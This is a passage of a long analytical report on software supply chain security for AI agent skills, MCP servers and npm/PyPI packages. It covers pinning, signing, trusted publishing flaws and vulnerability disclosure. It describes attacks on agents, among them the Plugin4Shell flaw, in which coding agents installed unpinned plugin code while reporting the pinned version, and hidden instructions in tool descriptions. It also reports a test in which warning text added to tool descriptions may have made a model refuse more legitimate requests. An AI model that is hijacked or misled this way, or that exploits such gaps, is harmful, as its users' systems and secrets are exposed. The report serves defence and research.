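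Most of the changes are probably ordinary maintenance. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers whose source code it checked, which is some evidence for this. However, it searched for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

### Whether servers that change are less safe

Kraishan also asked whether servers with silent changes have more security problems. The scanner raised at least one high-severity alert for 11.14% of the 14,353 servers. Many alerts were false, so Kraishan checked 42 alerts from each class of problem by hand and multiplied each class's alert rate by its precision, the share of alerts that proved real.

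| High-severity problem | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access checks | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Passes a caller's credentials on to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Lets input run as a command or code | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | No alerts to check | 0% |

The corrected shares add up to about 7.6%, since few servers have more than one of these problems. The correction matters most for command injection, which the raw alerts overstated about sixfold.

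The 7.6% is a rough estimate. One person did all the labelling, and with only 42 alerts per class, the corrected share for open servers could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4% to 7.9%. The method also removes false alarms but does not add flaws that the scanner missed, and Kraishan found a real problem in 2 of 120 files that the scanner had passed.

Among the 6,699 servers that had several versions and source code to scan, the odds of having a high-severity alert were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent changes as for the others (odds ratio 2.96, 95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the number of servers with a high-severity alert divided by the number without one.

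If about 11% of the 6,699 servers had a high-severity alert and about 41% had changed silently, as in the wider groups, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that roughly 18% of the silently changed servers had such an alert, compared with 7% of the rest. The silently changed servers would therefore be less than three times as likely to have one.

The data don't show that silent changes cause flaws. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both, since a publisher who edits listings without much process may also leave a server open to the network. Size and age could also explain the link. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found that larger and older servers had more high-severity alerts, and older servers have also had more time to change. The 2.96 figure comes from comparing two groups without adjusting for size or age, and it uses the uncorrected alerts.

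Kraishan proposes frequent changes as a warning sign that is easy to check, because a registry can detect them without access to the source code. Two in five multi-version servers show this sign, so it is too common to justify blocking a server, but it could help reviewers decide where to start.

Three of Kraishan's other proposals would make changes visible. The registry could keep a history of tool definitions, publish a comparison of each version with the last, and treat a move to another host as a major change that needs the user's consent again. Until the registry does this, the user's own software could remember the host and package hash from the first use and warn if either changes. Most host warnings would concern routine migrations, so users might learn to approve them without looking. A warning that named the old and new hosts and included the publisher's explanation would give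 users a basis for judging the change.

### What a hash guarantees

Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or, more strictly, to a hash. A program calculates the hash from the files, so any change to them produces a different hash. If Omar's employer stores the hash of the skill folder it reviewed, its installer can reject any later download whose hash differs. On GitHub, a commit hash identifies a snapshot of a whole repository in the same way.

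A version number is weaker because it identifies the same files every time only if the registry prevents them from being replaced, as ClawHub does. On GitHub, a repository's owner can move a version label to different code.

A matching hash shows that the files are the same ones the reviewer saw. It does not show that they were safe, and it doesn't identify who made them, which is a job for signatures. It also covers only the files that went into it, so a pinned skill can still change its behaviour in several ways:

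- **Outside instructions.** The agent may read a web page that the hash does not cover. A reviewer can ask the author to copy the text into the skill folder, where the hash will cover it.
- **Packages without a version.** If the pinned SKILL.md tells the agent to install a package by name alone, two users may get different releases of it.
- **Remote MCP servers.** The code is on the operator's machine, so the user has no files to check. An agent could store the tool descriptions that the user approved and ask again if they change, but the operator could still alter the code behind them.

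MCP servers that run on the user's own machine are easier to pin than remote ones. In the official registry, 73.1% of version records name a package and 35.9% give a remote address, and some do both. Anyone who had pinned one of the 15 normal versions of postmark-mcp would not have received the one that copied their emails.

### Old flaws and sudden updates

A pin keeps out fixes as well as harmful changes, as with Dana's PDF package, and authors on ClawHub seldom renew theirs.

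The alternative is a floating version, which accepts any release within a range, such as every 2.x release. A new installation of Dana's skill would automatically get version 2.2 of the package, but it would also get a harmful 2.3 if somebody hijacked the package.

Practitioners disagree about which risk is worse. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes a 2020 survey in which most npm developers preferred floating versions. A later survey of 17 experts and 134 developers ranked pinning among the three most cost-effective defences against supply chain attacks. Since about 2020, npm projects have moved towards pinning.

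To measure the trade-off, He and colleagues took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, and worked out which versions npm would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They did this once with the dependencies as developers had written them, mostly with floating versions, and once with every direct dependency pinned. They assumed that nobody edited the dependency lists during the year.

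| Average per project | As written | All direct dependencies pinned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | 47% more |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 | 27% more |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 | 18% fewer |
| Floating dependencies, direct and transitive | 432.35 | 427.83 | 1% fewer |

Floating versions clearly kept projects more up to date. The last row measures exposure to hijacked releases, because each floating dependency could automatically pull in a harmful update. By that measure, pinning brought almost no benefit on average.

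The main reason is that a project controls only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub repository in the sample had 11 of these and 150 transitive ones, whose versions other developers had chosen. If a project pins only the 11, most of the 150 can still change.

In large projects, pinning even increased the number of floating dependencies. Suppose a project uses packages A and B, which both need package C. If A can float, npm can often find versions of A and B that work with the same copy of C. If the project pins an old version of A that needs an old version of C, and B needs a newer one, npm installs both versions of C. Each brings its own dependencies, many of them floating.

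He and colleagues estimated how this effect grows with the number of dependencies, *n*. In their statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*). That is roughly 17% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 50 dependencies and roughly 13% more for one with 2,000. The decrease becomes an increase at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample had at least that many.

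The reversal is specific to npm, which can install several versions of the same package side by side. Most other installers, including Python's, must choose one version of each package. With those installers, He and colleagues expect pinning to have little benefit when most packages float, but not to increase exposure. The study counts places where a harmful update could arrive, not actual attacks. It also assumes that nobody edits the dependency lists, which makes pinning look worse. A developer who reviewed the pins every month would have fewer outdated packages than the table shows. For ClawHub the assumption is realistic, since so few authors update their pins.

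Most skills have few enough dependencies for pinning to work best. The exceptions are skills that coordinate others, like the Windows 95 design skill. Pins in such a skill cannot control the versions that the other skills require.

### Lock files and shared reviews

He and colleagues advise application developers to save a lock file with their code instead of only pinning direct dependencies, because a lock file also covers transitive dependencies. In their sample, 44.2% of the GitHub repositories included a lock file.

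npm ignores a package's own lock file when it installs the package as part of another project. A skill's script usually runs as a standalone program, so a lock file in its folder could protect users if the agent installs from it. Most npm skills on ClawHub have no lock file.

Someone still has to update a lock file, and the timing matters because updating too soon risks installing a hijacked release, while updating too late leaves known flaws in place. The hijacked releases of Nx, Cline and axios were available only for hours, while the typical known flaw in a born-vulnerable skill had been public for almost two years. Waiting a few days before accepting a new release would have avoided all three hijacks and delayed fixes only slightly. It would not have helped against tampering that took longer to discover, such as the altered Paperclip skills, which stayed up for weeks. Urgent security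 fixes would also need an exemption from the wait.

He and colleagues propose that a few people do the reviewing for everyone. They simulated attacks on the 1,000 npm packages with the greatest reach. With no defence, compromising one of these would affect 1.93% of npm downloads on average. They then assumed that the maintainers of selected packages pinned their dependencies, checked every update and passed on the safe ones immediately.

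| Packages whose maintainers review updates | Reduction in average reach, pinning direct dependencies | Reduction in average reach, pinning transitive dependencies too |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 75.8% |

The larger reductions would require npm to let a package pass its lock file on to the projects that use it. The simulation is also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers recognise every malicious update and never cause delays. Seddik's proposal to start reviews with the most copied skill repositories rests on the same idea.

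### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the installer checks that it received the pinned content. In September 2026 AIR disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not make this check, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell.

Marketplaces that distribute plugins for these agents can pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that the files they installed came from it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent reported the pinned version. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as safe from later changes to the repository's branches.

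Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. The check has to be in the agent, because the agent fetches the files. AIR says marketplaces could block some, but not all, versions of the attack by limiting where plugins come from.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything once a plugin is installed. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could change without the user noticing. The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository, and could be a dishonest author, someone using a stolen account, or the new owner of an abandoned repository.

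AIR's claim that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable" is based on how many people use the four products, but an attacker could have reached only those who had a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and says its own customers were not affected. Its claim that this was the first supply chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem is doubtful, since Li and Gao had already shown in 2025 that strangers could take over the repositories behind hundreds of MCP listings. There is good evidence that the check was missing, because two vendors fixed the problem.

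Digital Matters, a small trade site, compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor has published or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | The release notes do not mention the fix, which Anthropic confirmed to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentions the new check, and AIR tested the fix on 12 August |
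| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No mention of a fix in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it had retired the product and would not repair it |

Google had moved individual users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Digital Matters found no CVE number and no security advisory from any of the four vendors. The Hacker News had reported the same on 18 September.

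Scanners that rely on CVE numbers therefore miss old versions of Claude Code and Codex. AIR published its report three months after the fixed release of Claude Code, and nothing in the release notes suggested that users should update quickly. Silence during that time had a benefit, because Codex users were still waiting for their fix and a public description could have helped attackers. Once AIR had published its findings, that reason no longer applied to either product.

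Users of Claude Code and Codex need at least the versions in the table. For all four agents, Digital Matters recommends limiting who can add plugin sources and checking which repositories the pins refer to. Trent suggests turning off automatic updates where an agent does not fully verify plugins, though this also delays fixes to the plugins. An organisation that has reviewed a plugin can also compare the installed files with the reviewed commit, using a tool that does not rely on the agent's own report.

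## Signing and proof of origin

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but a digital signature can also show who published it. Traditionally, a publisher signs a file with a secret key and shares a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the file.

The publisher's secret key is the weak point of signing, because anyone who copies it can sign malware in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an online identity.

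### How Sigstore signs a release

Suppose the maintainers of Dana's PDF package publish version 2.2 on PyPI from a build workflow, a script that GitHub runs on its own machines.

1. GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow file are running.
2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow and expires within minutes.
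3. The workflow calculates the hash of the release file and signs a statement that contains it. This signed statement is called an attestation. The workflow then discards the secret key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The entry shows that the workflow signed while its certificate was valid.
5. The workflow uploads the file and the attestation, and PyPI publishes both.
6. An installer can recalculate the hash and check the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It then has to compare the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones it expects.

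Without the comparison in step 6, an installer would accept any valid signature, including an attacker's.

npm added provenance based on Sigstore in 2023, and PyPI added attestations in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). npm also signs every release with its own key. That signature shows that a file came from npm, but malware on npm has it too.

### SLSA levels and trusted publishing

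SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for provenance. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that a SLSA record identifies the build service and describes the build instructions, settings and dependencies. The standard's build levels reflect how hard the record is to forge.

| SLSA build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The publisher provides provenance, which may be unsigned |
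| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps |

Trusted publishing lets a registry accept releases from a named build workflow, so the project doesn't have to store a publishing token that somebody could steal. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, npm checks the workflow's identity token and returns a credential that expires within minutes. npm made this available to everyone in July 2025 and automatically adds provenance to packages published this way, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). GitHub lists PyPI and several other registries that also support it.

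Setting up trusted publishing does not revoke a project's old tokens. In 2024 attackers published two malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, through the project's own workflow. They then uploaded two more with a token the project had not revoked. npm now lets maintainers block uploads made with tokens.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a particular identity signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the code is safe or free of known flaws. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

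| Problem | Would signing stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Born-vulnerable skill | No | Dana can sign a skill that needs the outdated PDF package |
| Lookalike name | No, unless the user checks the signer | The attacker can sign the lookalike with their own identity |
| Stolen publishing token | Yes, if the registry or installer requires the project's usual attestation | The token alone does not let the attacker sign as the project's workflow |
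| Compromised build workflow | No | The workflow signs the malware as it would any other release |

A stolen GitHub token can be more dangerous than a stolen npm token. If the GitHub token allows changes to the repository, an attacker can add malware to the source and let the project's real workflow build and sign it.

Attackers have used compromised workflows to publish malicious packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the project's own trusted publisher. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes a September case in which a compromised npm package had valid provenance.

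GitHub says that since June 2026 it has limited the ability of less trusted workflows to change saved files that they share with other workflows. Attackers had used those files to reach the workflows that publish releases.

### Adoption on npm and PyPI

Few packages have attestations, but they are much more common among popular and active ones. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest release of each package in four registries, including npm and PyPI, and found that 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation, depending on the registry.

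Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. In a partly overlapping set of samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. These shares are higher mainly because the study included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, a condition that 13.7% of the randomly chosen candidates in one of its samples met.

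Most installers do not use this evidence by default. npm checks attestations through a separate command, and Python's pip installs a package whether or not it has one. PyPI shows visitors whether a release has provenance, but an agent that installs from the command line does not see that page.

### Would missing provenance have revealed past hijacks?

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional policy that uses this evidence. Since November 2025, users have been able to make it refuse any release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier release of the same package. A trusted publisher counts as the strongest proof in the version that Santos-Grueiro mainly tested, followed by provenance alone.

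Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of real packages. The policy would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, in 5 of the 12 attacks. These included the hijacks of axios and Nx and the ultralytics releases uploaded with the old token. In the other seven attacks, the packages had no earlier attestations, so the policy would not have flagged releases without them.

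Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had taken over since April 2023, 289 (17.5%) already had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. A few large campaigns dominate this set, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5% to 43.9%.

These results show only what the policy could have caught. The registries had removed the malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their records from public reports. For two of the five flagged attacks, he inferred that the releases lacked provenance.

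The policy checks whether a release has provenance, but not whether the provenance names the right repository. Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers who knew about the policy and had the same access could also have avoided 15 of the 17 flags by adding evidence of their own.

Checking the signer's identity would close part of this gap, but the check has to ignore harmless changes. A Sigstore certificate includes the branch or version label as well as the repository and workflow. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity from one release to the next, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases triggered an alert. Leaving out the branch and label cut this to 13.9%.

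### The cost of refusing weaker evidence

The policy also blocks legitimate releases. In Santos-Grueiro's test, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones.

One release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In 2023 the developers of semver, a tool for comparing version numbers, fixed a vulnerability and published the fix with provenance. A maintainer then added the fix to an older series and published it by hand as version 6.3.1, without provenance, so the policy treats that release as a possible takeover.

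Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use the policy, and 994 of them exempt semver 6.3.1. Exempting one exact version is fairly safe, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages. Exempting all of axios would let in both the maintainers' version 0.30.3 and the attacker's 0.30.4.

Refusing every release less than a day old would have worked better than the policy in these attacks. It would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and the policy would have flagged the other five. The two measures complement each other because the policy can flag a suspicious release that stays online for more than a day.

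A registry can also stop some attacks before a release appears by letting packages refuse uploads made with tokens. If every affected package had used this setting, it would have blocked the 20 malicious releases that relied on a stolen token, but not the other 21, which came from attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account.

### Checking a release by rebuilding it

A compromised build workflow still produces valid attestations, so users need other evidence. One option is to rebuild the package from its public source and compare the result with the published file. A mismatch may mean that something added code during the build. This method cannot detect malware already in the source.

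Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical or differed only in ways that don't affect how the code runs, such as timestamps.

| Share of sampled packages with a matching rebuild | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Packages without an attestation | 27% | 32% |
| Packages with an attestation | 53% | 75% |

These percentages are calculated from the rates Solarin and colleagues report. The sample excludes packages with no public repository linked from the registry, so the shares for all packages would be lower.

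Attestations themselves explain little of the difference between the rows. An attestation identifies the source version to rebuild from, but when the researchers ignored this information, the share fell by only 1.5 percentage points for npm and 3.6 for PyPI. Projects that publish attestations also tend to have more repeatable builds.

A failed match is a weak warning sign. In a sample the researchers examined closely, 61% of the causes were ordinary features of the build, such as a newer version of a build tool or files the workflow had generated. An installer that refused every package it could not reproduce would reject nearly half of the npm packages with provenance.

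### The October 2026 flaw in npm trusted publishing

The reliability of trusted publishing depends on how the registry identifies a repository. The security firm Bloom Security found that npm identified a newly registered repository by its name and did not check the permanent number that GitHub gives every repository and includes in the identity token.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that, as a result, a stranger could claim the old name of a renamed, moved or deleted repository and publish new versions of its package without stealing a password or token. The malicious release would also have valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. In 2025, Li and Gao found a similar weakness in MCP catalogues.

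Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That is an average of several hundred each, so most were small. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether attackers used it. GitHub already blocks the reuse of some popular repository names, but Bloom says it counted only packages whose old names were available.

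The flaw affected only trusted publishing setups that had never published a release, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). For example, a maintainer might have registered a repository but kept publishing by hand.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report of 6 June. A new setup now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes a release through it. The first release ties the setup to what npm's documentation calls the repository's "immutable identity". In a statement to Help Net Security, GitHub said the change limits the risk of trusting a name that changes ownership. A maintainer who switches to another repository must create a new setup with its own 48-hour limit.

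Bloom argues that AI agents increase the reach of such flaws because they install so many packages. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and almost 350 on a developer's. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages open to takeover, but did not report that anyone had hijacked it.

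### Signing for skills and MCP servers

The Agent Skills format does not define a signature, so each company or registry has its own approach.

| Scheme | What it checks | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's signed skills | Whether the whole skill folder matches NVIDIA's signature | When the user runs a separate tool |
| ClawHub's trusted publishing | Whether a plugin release comes from the registered workflow | When the publisher uploads it |
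| Official MCP registry | Whether the server's npm package contains the same server name as the listing | When the publisher adds the listing |
| ToolHive | The signature and provenance of MCP servers in its built-in registry | Automatically, when the user starts a server |

NVIDIA's scheme is the closest to full signing for skills. It uses a format that the Open Source Security Foundation developed for AI models, and the signature covers every file in the skill's folder, including SKILL.md and scripts. The check fails if anyone changes or adds a file. NVIDIA signs a skill after scanning and reviewing it, so a user who checks the signature knows the files are the ones NVIDIA reviewed.

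A signature of this kind would help with copied skills, because the signature file is copied with the rest of the folder. If Dana signed her invoice skill, Omar's exact copy would still show that it came from her. The signature would not show that she had since released a fix, and the check would fail if Omar edited the folder.

ClawHub offers trusted publishing for plugins, but a publisher has to upload the first release by hand or with a token, according to OpenClaw. GitHub's skill installer records a skill's source in SKILL.md as ordinary text that anyone can edit. GitHub recommends but does not require that skill authors turn on immutable releases, which even an attacker who controls the repository cannot change.

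The official MCP registry checks that a package and its listing belong together. According to MCP Registry's *Package Types*, an npm package's settings file must contain the server's registered name. This check stops a stranger from creating a listing for somebody else's package, but an attacker who controls the package can still publish a harmful version.

ToolHive, Stacklok's program for running MCP servers, is the only one of the four that checks signatures and provenance for the user. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* says that ToolHive compares a server's build record with the expected source and workflow, then allows the server, warns the user or blocks it. The automatic check covers only servers from ToolHive's own registry.

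*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends that authors sign every skill they publish in a marketplace. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a signing system modelled on Sigstore as future work. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes making each skill a signed credential that the agent's software checks during installation.

Another proposal, in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), is for a marketplace or independent assessor to examine one version of a skill, list what it can do and sign the list. An agent could then see that a skill described as only reading invoices can also send files over the internet. The researchers have not built this system, and they warn that an assessor could miss some of a skill's behaviour.

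## Disclosure and security advisories

A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed release. Users learn about the flaw through a separate process, which begins with a report to the maintainers and should end with a warning to everyone who has an affected version.

### From a private report to an alert

The flaw in Dana's PDF package would normally go through these steps:

1. The person who finds the flaw tells the package's maintainers privately. On GitHub, a project can offer a private reporting form and a file called SECURITY.md that explains whom to contact.
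2. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a fix and draft an advisory.
3. They request a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name.
4. They release version 2.2 and publish the advisory.
5. Databases import the advisory, and scanners alert anyone whose dependency file lists version 2.1.

Only a CVE Numbering Authority can issue a CVE number. The CVE Program authorises each of these organisations to cover a defined range of products. Many large software companies cover their own products. GitHub covers open-source projects on its platform, so a maintainer can request a number while drafting an advisory there. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme, handles flaws that no other authority covers.

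A CVE record does not always identify the affected package by its registry name. GitHub's reviewers match advisories to packages on registries such as npm and PyPI. OSV's entries can also identify the code change that fixed the flaw.

### Gaps in the records

Zhang and colleagues needed the code change behind each fix to recover OpenClaw's code as it was before the fix. GitHub's advisory interface does not supply these changes, so the researchers looked them up in OSV. They could not recover the change for 130 of the 602 advisories (22%).

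Most OpenClaw users only need to know which version contains the fix. The code change itself matters to people who have the code without a reliable version number. A scanner that searches for copied code needs both the faulty and the repaired code for comparison, and a reviewer checking whether a flaw is reachable needs to find the function involved. Without the code change, a scanner can only compare version numbers, and many skills have none.

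Other advisories lack a link to the source code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examined 35,774 GitHub-reviewed advisories and could not connect 4,431 of them (12%) to a GitHub repository, though some of that software may be hosted elsewhere. Among the repositories it could identify, OpenClaw had the most advisories, with 629, followed by the machine-learning library TensorFlow, with 421.

*Never Emitted* (2026), a study of how vulnerability records credit the people who report flaws, found two other kinds of defect in about 300 records. Six advisories cited CVE numbers that the CVE Program's service did not recognise. Another advisory was available through GitHub's interface but missing from the bulk copy that other databases import. A scanner that relies on the bulk copy would miss that flaw, and its user would have no reason to suspect a gap. The sample was too small and specialised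 to show how common such errors are.

### Where the process breaks down for skills

Dana's invoice script has its own flaw, the unchecked file name. Reporting that flaw and warning her users would be harder than doing the same for the PDF package.

| Step | Package on npm or PyPI | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the author | The registry often links to the project | The skill format does not require a source or contact |
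| Identify what is affected | Unique name and version number | Most skills on SkillsMP share a name with another, and only a fifth give a version |
| Find other affected software | Projects list the package as a dependency | A copied folder usually has no record of its origin |
| Warn users | Commands such as npm's audit look up known flaws | ClawHub's documented commands include no such check |

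A skill's author could publish an advisory in their own GitHub repository, but a scanner that matches package names would not connect the advisory to a skill folder. If the author shared the skill only as a folder in a chat group, there might be no public place to report the flaw.

ClawHub is better placed than the other catalogues to fix this because each of its skills has its own install identifier and permanent version records, and the installer keeps a lock file. The registry could publish an advisory for particular versions of Dana's skill, and the installer could warn people who have them. ClawHub does not appear to publish such advisories yet. Li and colleagues recommend that registries publish advisories for confirmed flaws, starting with those an agent can reach.

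They also recommend one alert for each group of near-identical skills. They found 2,538 such groups on ClawHub, about a fifth of which included copies by different authors. A group alert would cover copies on the same registry even if nobody had recorded where they came from. Omar's copy is on GitHub, so his users would still get no warning unless SkillsMP used the same advisories.

MCP servers fit the existing system better, because many are npm or PyPI packages. An advisory can name the package and its affected versions, as Padilla's do. But the databases have no separate category for MCP servers, so finding their flaws takes a keyword search. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), Shi, Fu and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of CVE records, for "MCP" in February 2026. Only 35 of the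 116 results concerned open-source MCP servers. The researchers then read the public issue lists of 100 popular servers and found 18 flaws that the search had missed, about a third of their total of 53.

The flaws that reach vulnerability databases may not be typical. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, 21 of the 24 flaws were rated critical or high, compared with about a third of the OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied. The study suggests that MCP servers' access to files and databases makes their flaws more serious. People may also be less likely to request a CVE number for a minor flaw in a small project.

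### How often maintainers fix reported flaws

Shi and colleagues followed what happened to their 53 flaws, which affected 45 MCP servers.

| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a high priority | 33 | 62% |
| Fixed as a low priority | 8 | 15% |
| Replied but did not fix | 9 | 17% |
| Did not reply | 3 | 6% |

The 41 fixes came an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. The other 12 flaws were still unfixed when the study ended, after being public for an average of 92.3 days, so their final delays will be longer.

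Four of the 41 fixes did not work, which leaves 37 of the 53 flaws (70%) repaired. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text, could be made to open private pages on its own network. Its maintainers restricted the addresses it accepts, but a user pointed out that the check could still be bypassed. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code across three files, so a maintainer working alone in spare time may need a while to write and test one.

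This repair rate is probably higher than that of MCP servers in general, because Shi and colleagues looked for unlisted flaws only in popular projects, and flaws with a CVE number have already received attention. Padilla, who searched the open internet, found that many projects had no security contact. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study that also reported flaws to server developers, notes that some repositories had no SECURITY.md file.

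If a project has no private reporting channel, a researcher may have to use its public issue list, where attackers can read the report too. Padilla did this for some servers. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) found 180 genuine security reports among OpenClaw's public issues, of which 137 were closed and 43 still open. A closed issue is not necessarily fixed, because maintainers can also close a report as a duplicate or decline to act on it.

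Users can sometimes reduce the risk before a fix is available. Shi and colleagues added risk warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads and had the model reconsider each call before making it. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 63.9% to 0.13%. Warnings about the wrong type of flaw, without the extra check, still cut the success rate to 12.75%, which suggests that the warnings made the model more cautious in general. It may therefore also have refused more legitimate requests, which the tests did not measure.

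### Reports about skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and found 520 that exposed passwords or access keys. In 437 of them the cause was carelessness, and the other 83 were malicious. The researchers reported all 520 to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours and removed the malicious ones.

Of the 107 careless skills with a password or key written into their files, 91.6% were fixed. The most common problem, a script that printed secret values where the agent could read them, affected 352 skills, but the study does not report how many of those were fixed.

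The same passwords and keys also remained in more than 50 forks. The owner can protect users of every copy by cancelling the exposed key, because it then stops working everywhere. But a coding mistake like Dana's has to be fixed separately in each copy.

On ClawHub, Li and colleagues found 381 skills with at least one confirmed risk: a reachable package flaw, an exploitable flaw in the skill's own code, or a secret printed for the agent to read. They reported the flaws to the registry's operators. Six months after the March snapshot, 83% of the 381 skills were still listed, and together they had 529,181 downloads.

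This does not show that disclosure failed. A malicious skill should be removed, but a developer who fixes a legitimate one would normally leave it on the registry. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 381 still had the same flaw. They also do not say when they contacted ClawHub or whether its operators told the developers, so some developers may have had little time to respond or never heard about the problem.

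The figure suggests that the reports led to few removals. Of the 1,555 skills that used a package version with a known flaw, 1,279 (82%) were also still listed, although few of those flaws were reachable. Skills with a confirmed risk thus disappeared at about the same rate as skills that were mostly not exploitable, and ordinary turnover could explain both rates.

To find out whether disclosure works, researchers would have to check the current version of each skill for the reported flaw. They would also need a comparison group of similar unreported flaws, because authors sometimes remove flaws while rewriting code for other reasons. They could create this group by delaying some reports for a few weeks, but that would leave users of those skills exposed.

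### When to publish

Most researchers give maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Padilla allowed 90 days, a common limit. *MCP-in-SoS* sent developers the exact location of each flaw and a demonstration, but published only overall results.

The main reason to delay public disclosure is that it helps attackers. The coding agent Cline was hijacked eight days after a researcher publicly described the weakness behind the attack. By contrast, the MCP server fixes in Shi and colleagues' study took more than a month on average. One attack does not establish how quickly attackers usually act, but it shows that a fix that takes a month can come too late.

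Waiting too long to publish a flaw also carries risks, because attackers may find it independently. Users who know about the flaw can switch off the affected tool or run it in a sandbox, and a deadline puts pressure on maintainers who would otherwise ignore the report. Publication does not always lead to attacks. Hundreds of OpenClaw's flaws are public, with little sign so far of large-scale exploitation.

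Once a fix is public, attackers can work out the flaw from the changed code, so there is less reason to delay the advisory. Publishing the advisory together with the fixed version is therefore safest.

Skills make the decision harder because publication protects users only if the warning reaches them. If the flaw in Dana's script became public today, attackers could look for the script in other repositories, but Omar's users would get no alert. Keeping the flaw secret would not protect them for long, since anyone who reads the script can find it. A registry could reduce the risk by finding the copies first, warning their owners, and then publishing a list of affected versions without exploit instructions.

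### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required some software makers to report attacks on their products. The act, published as *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (EUR-Lex, 2024), sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include software. Most of its other obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

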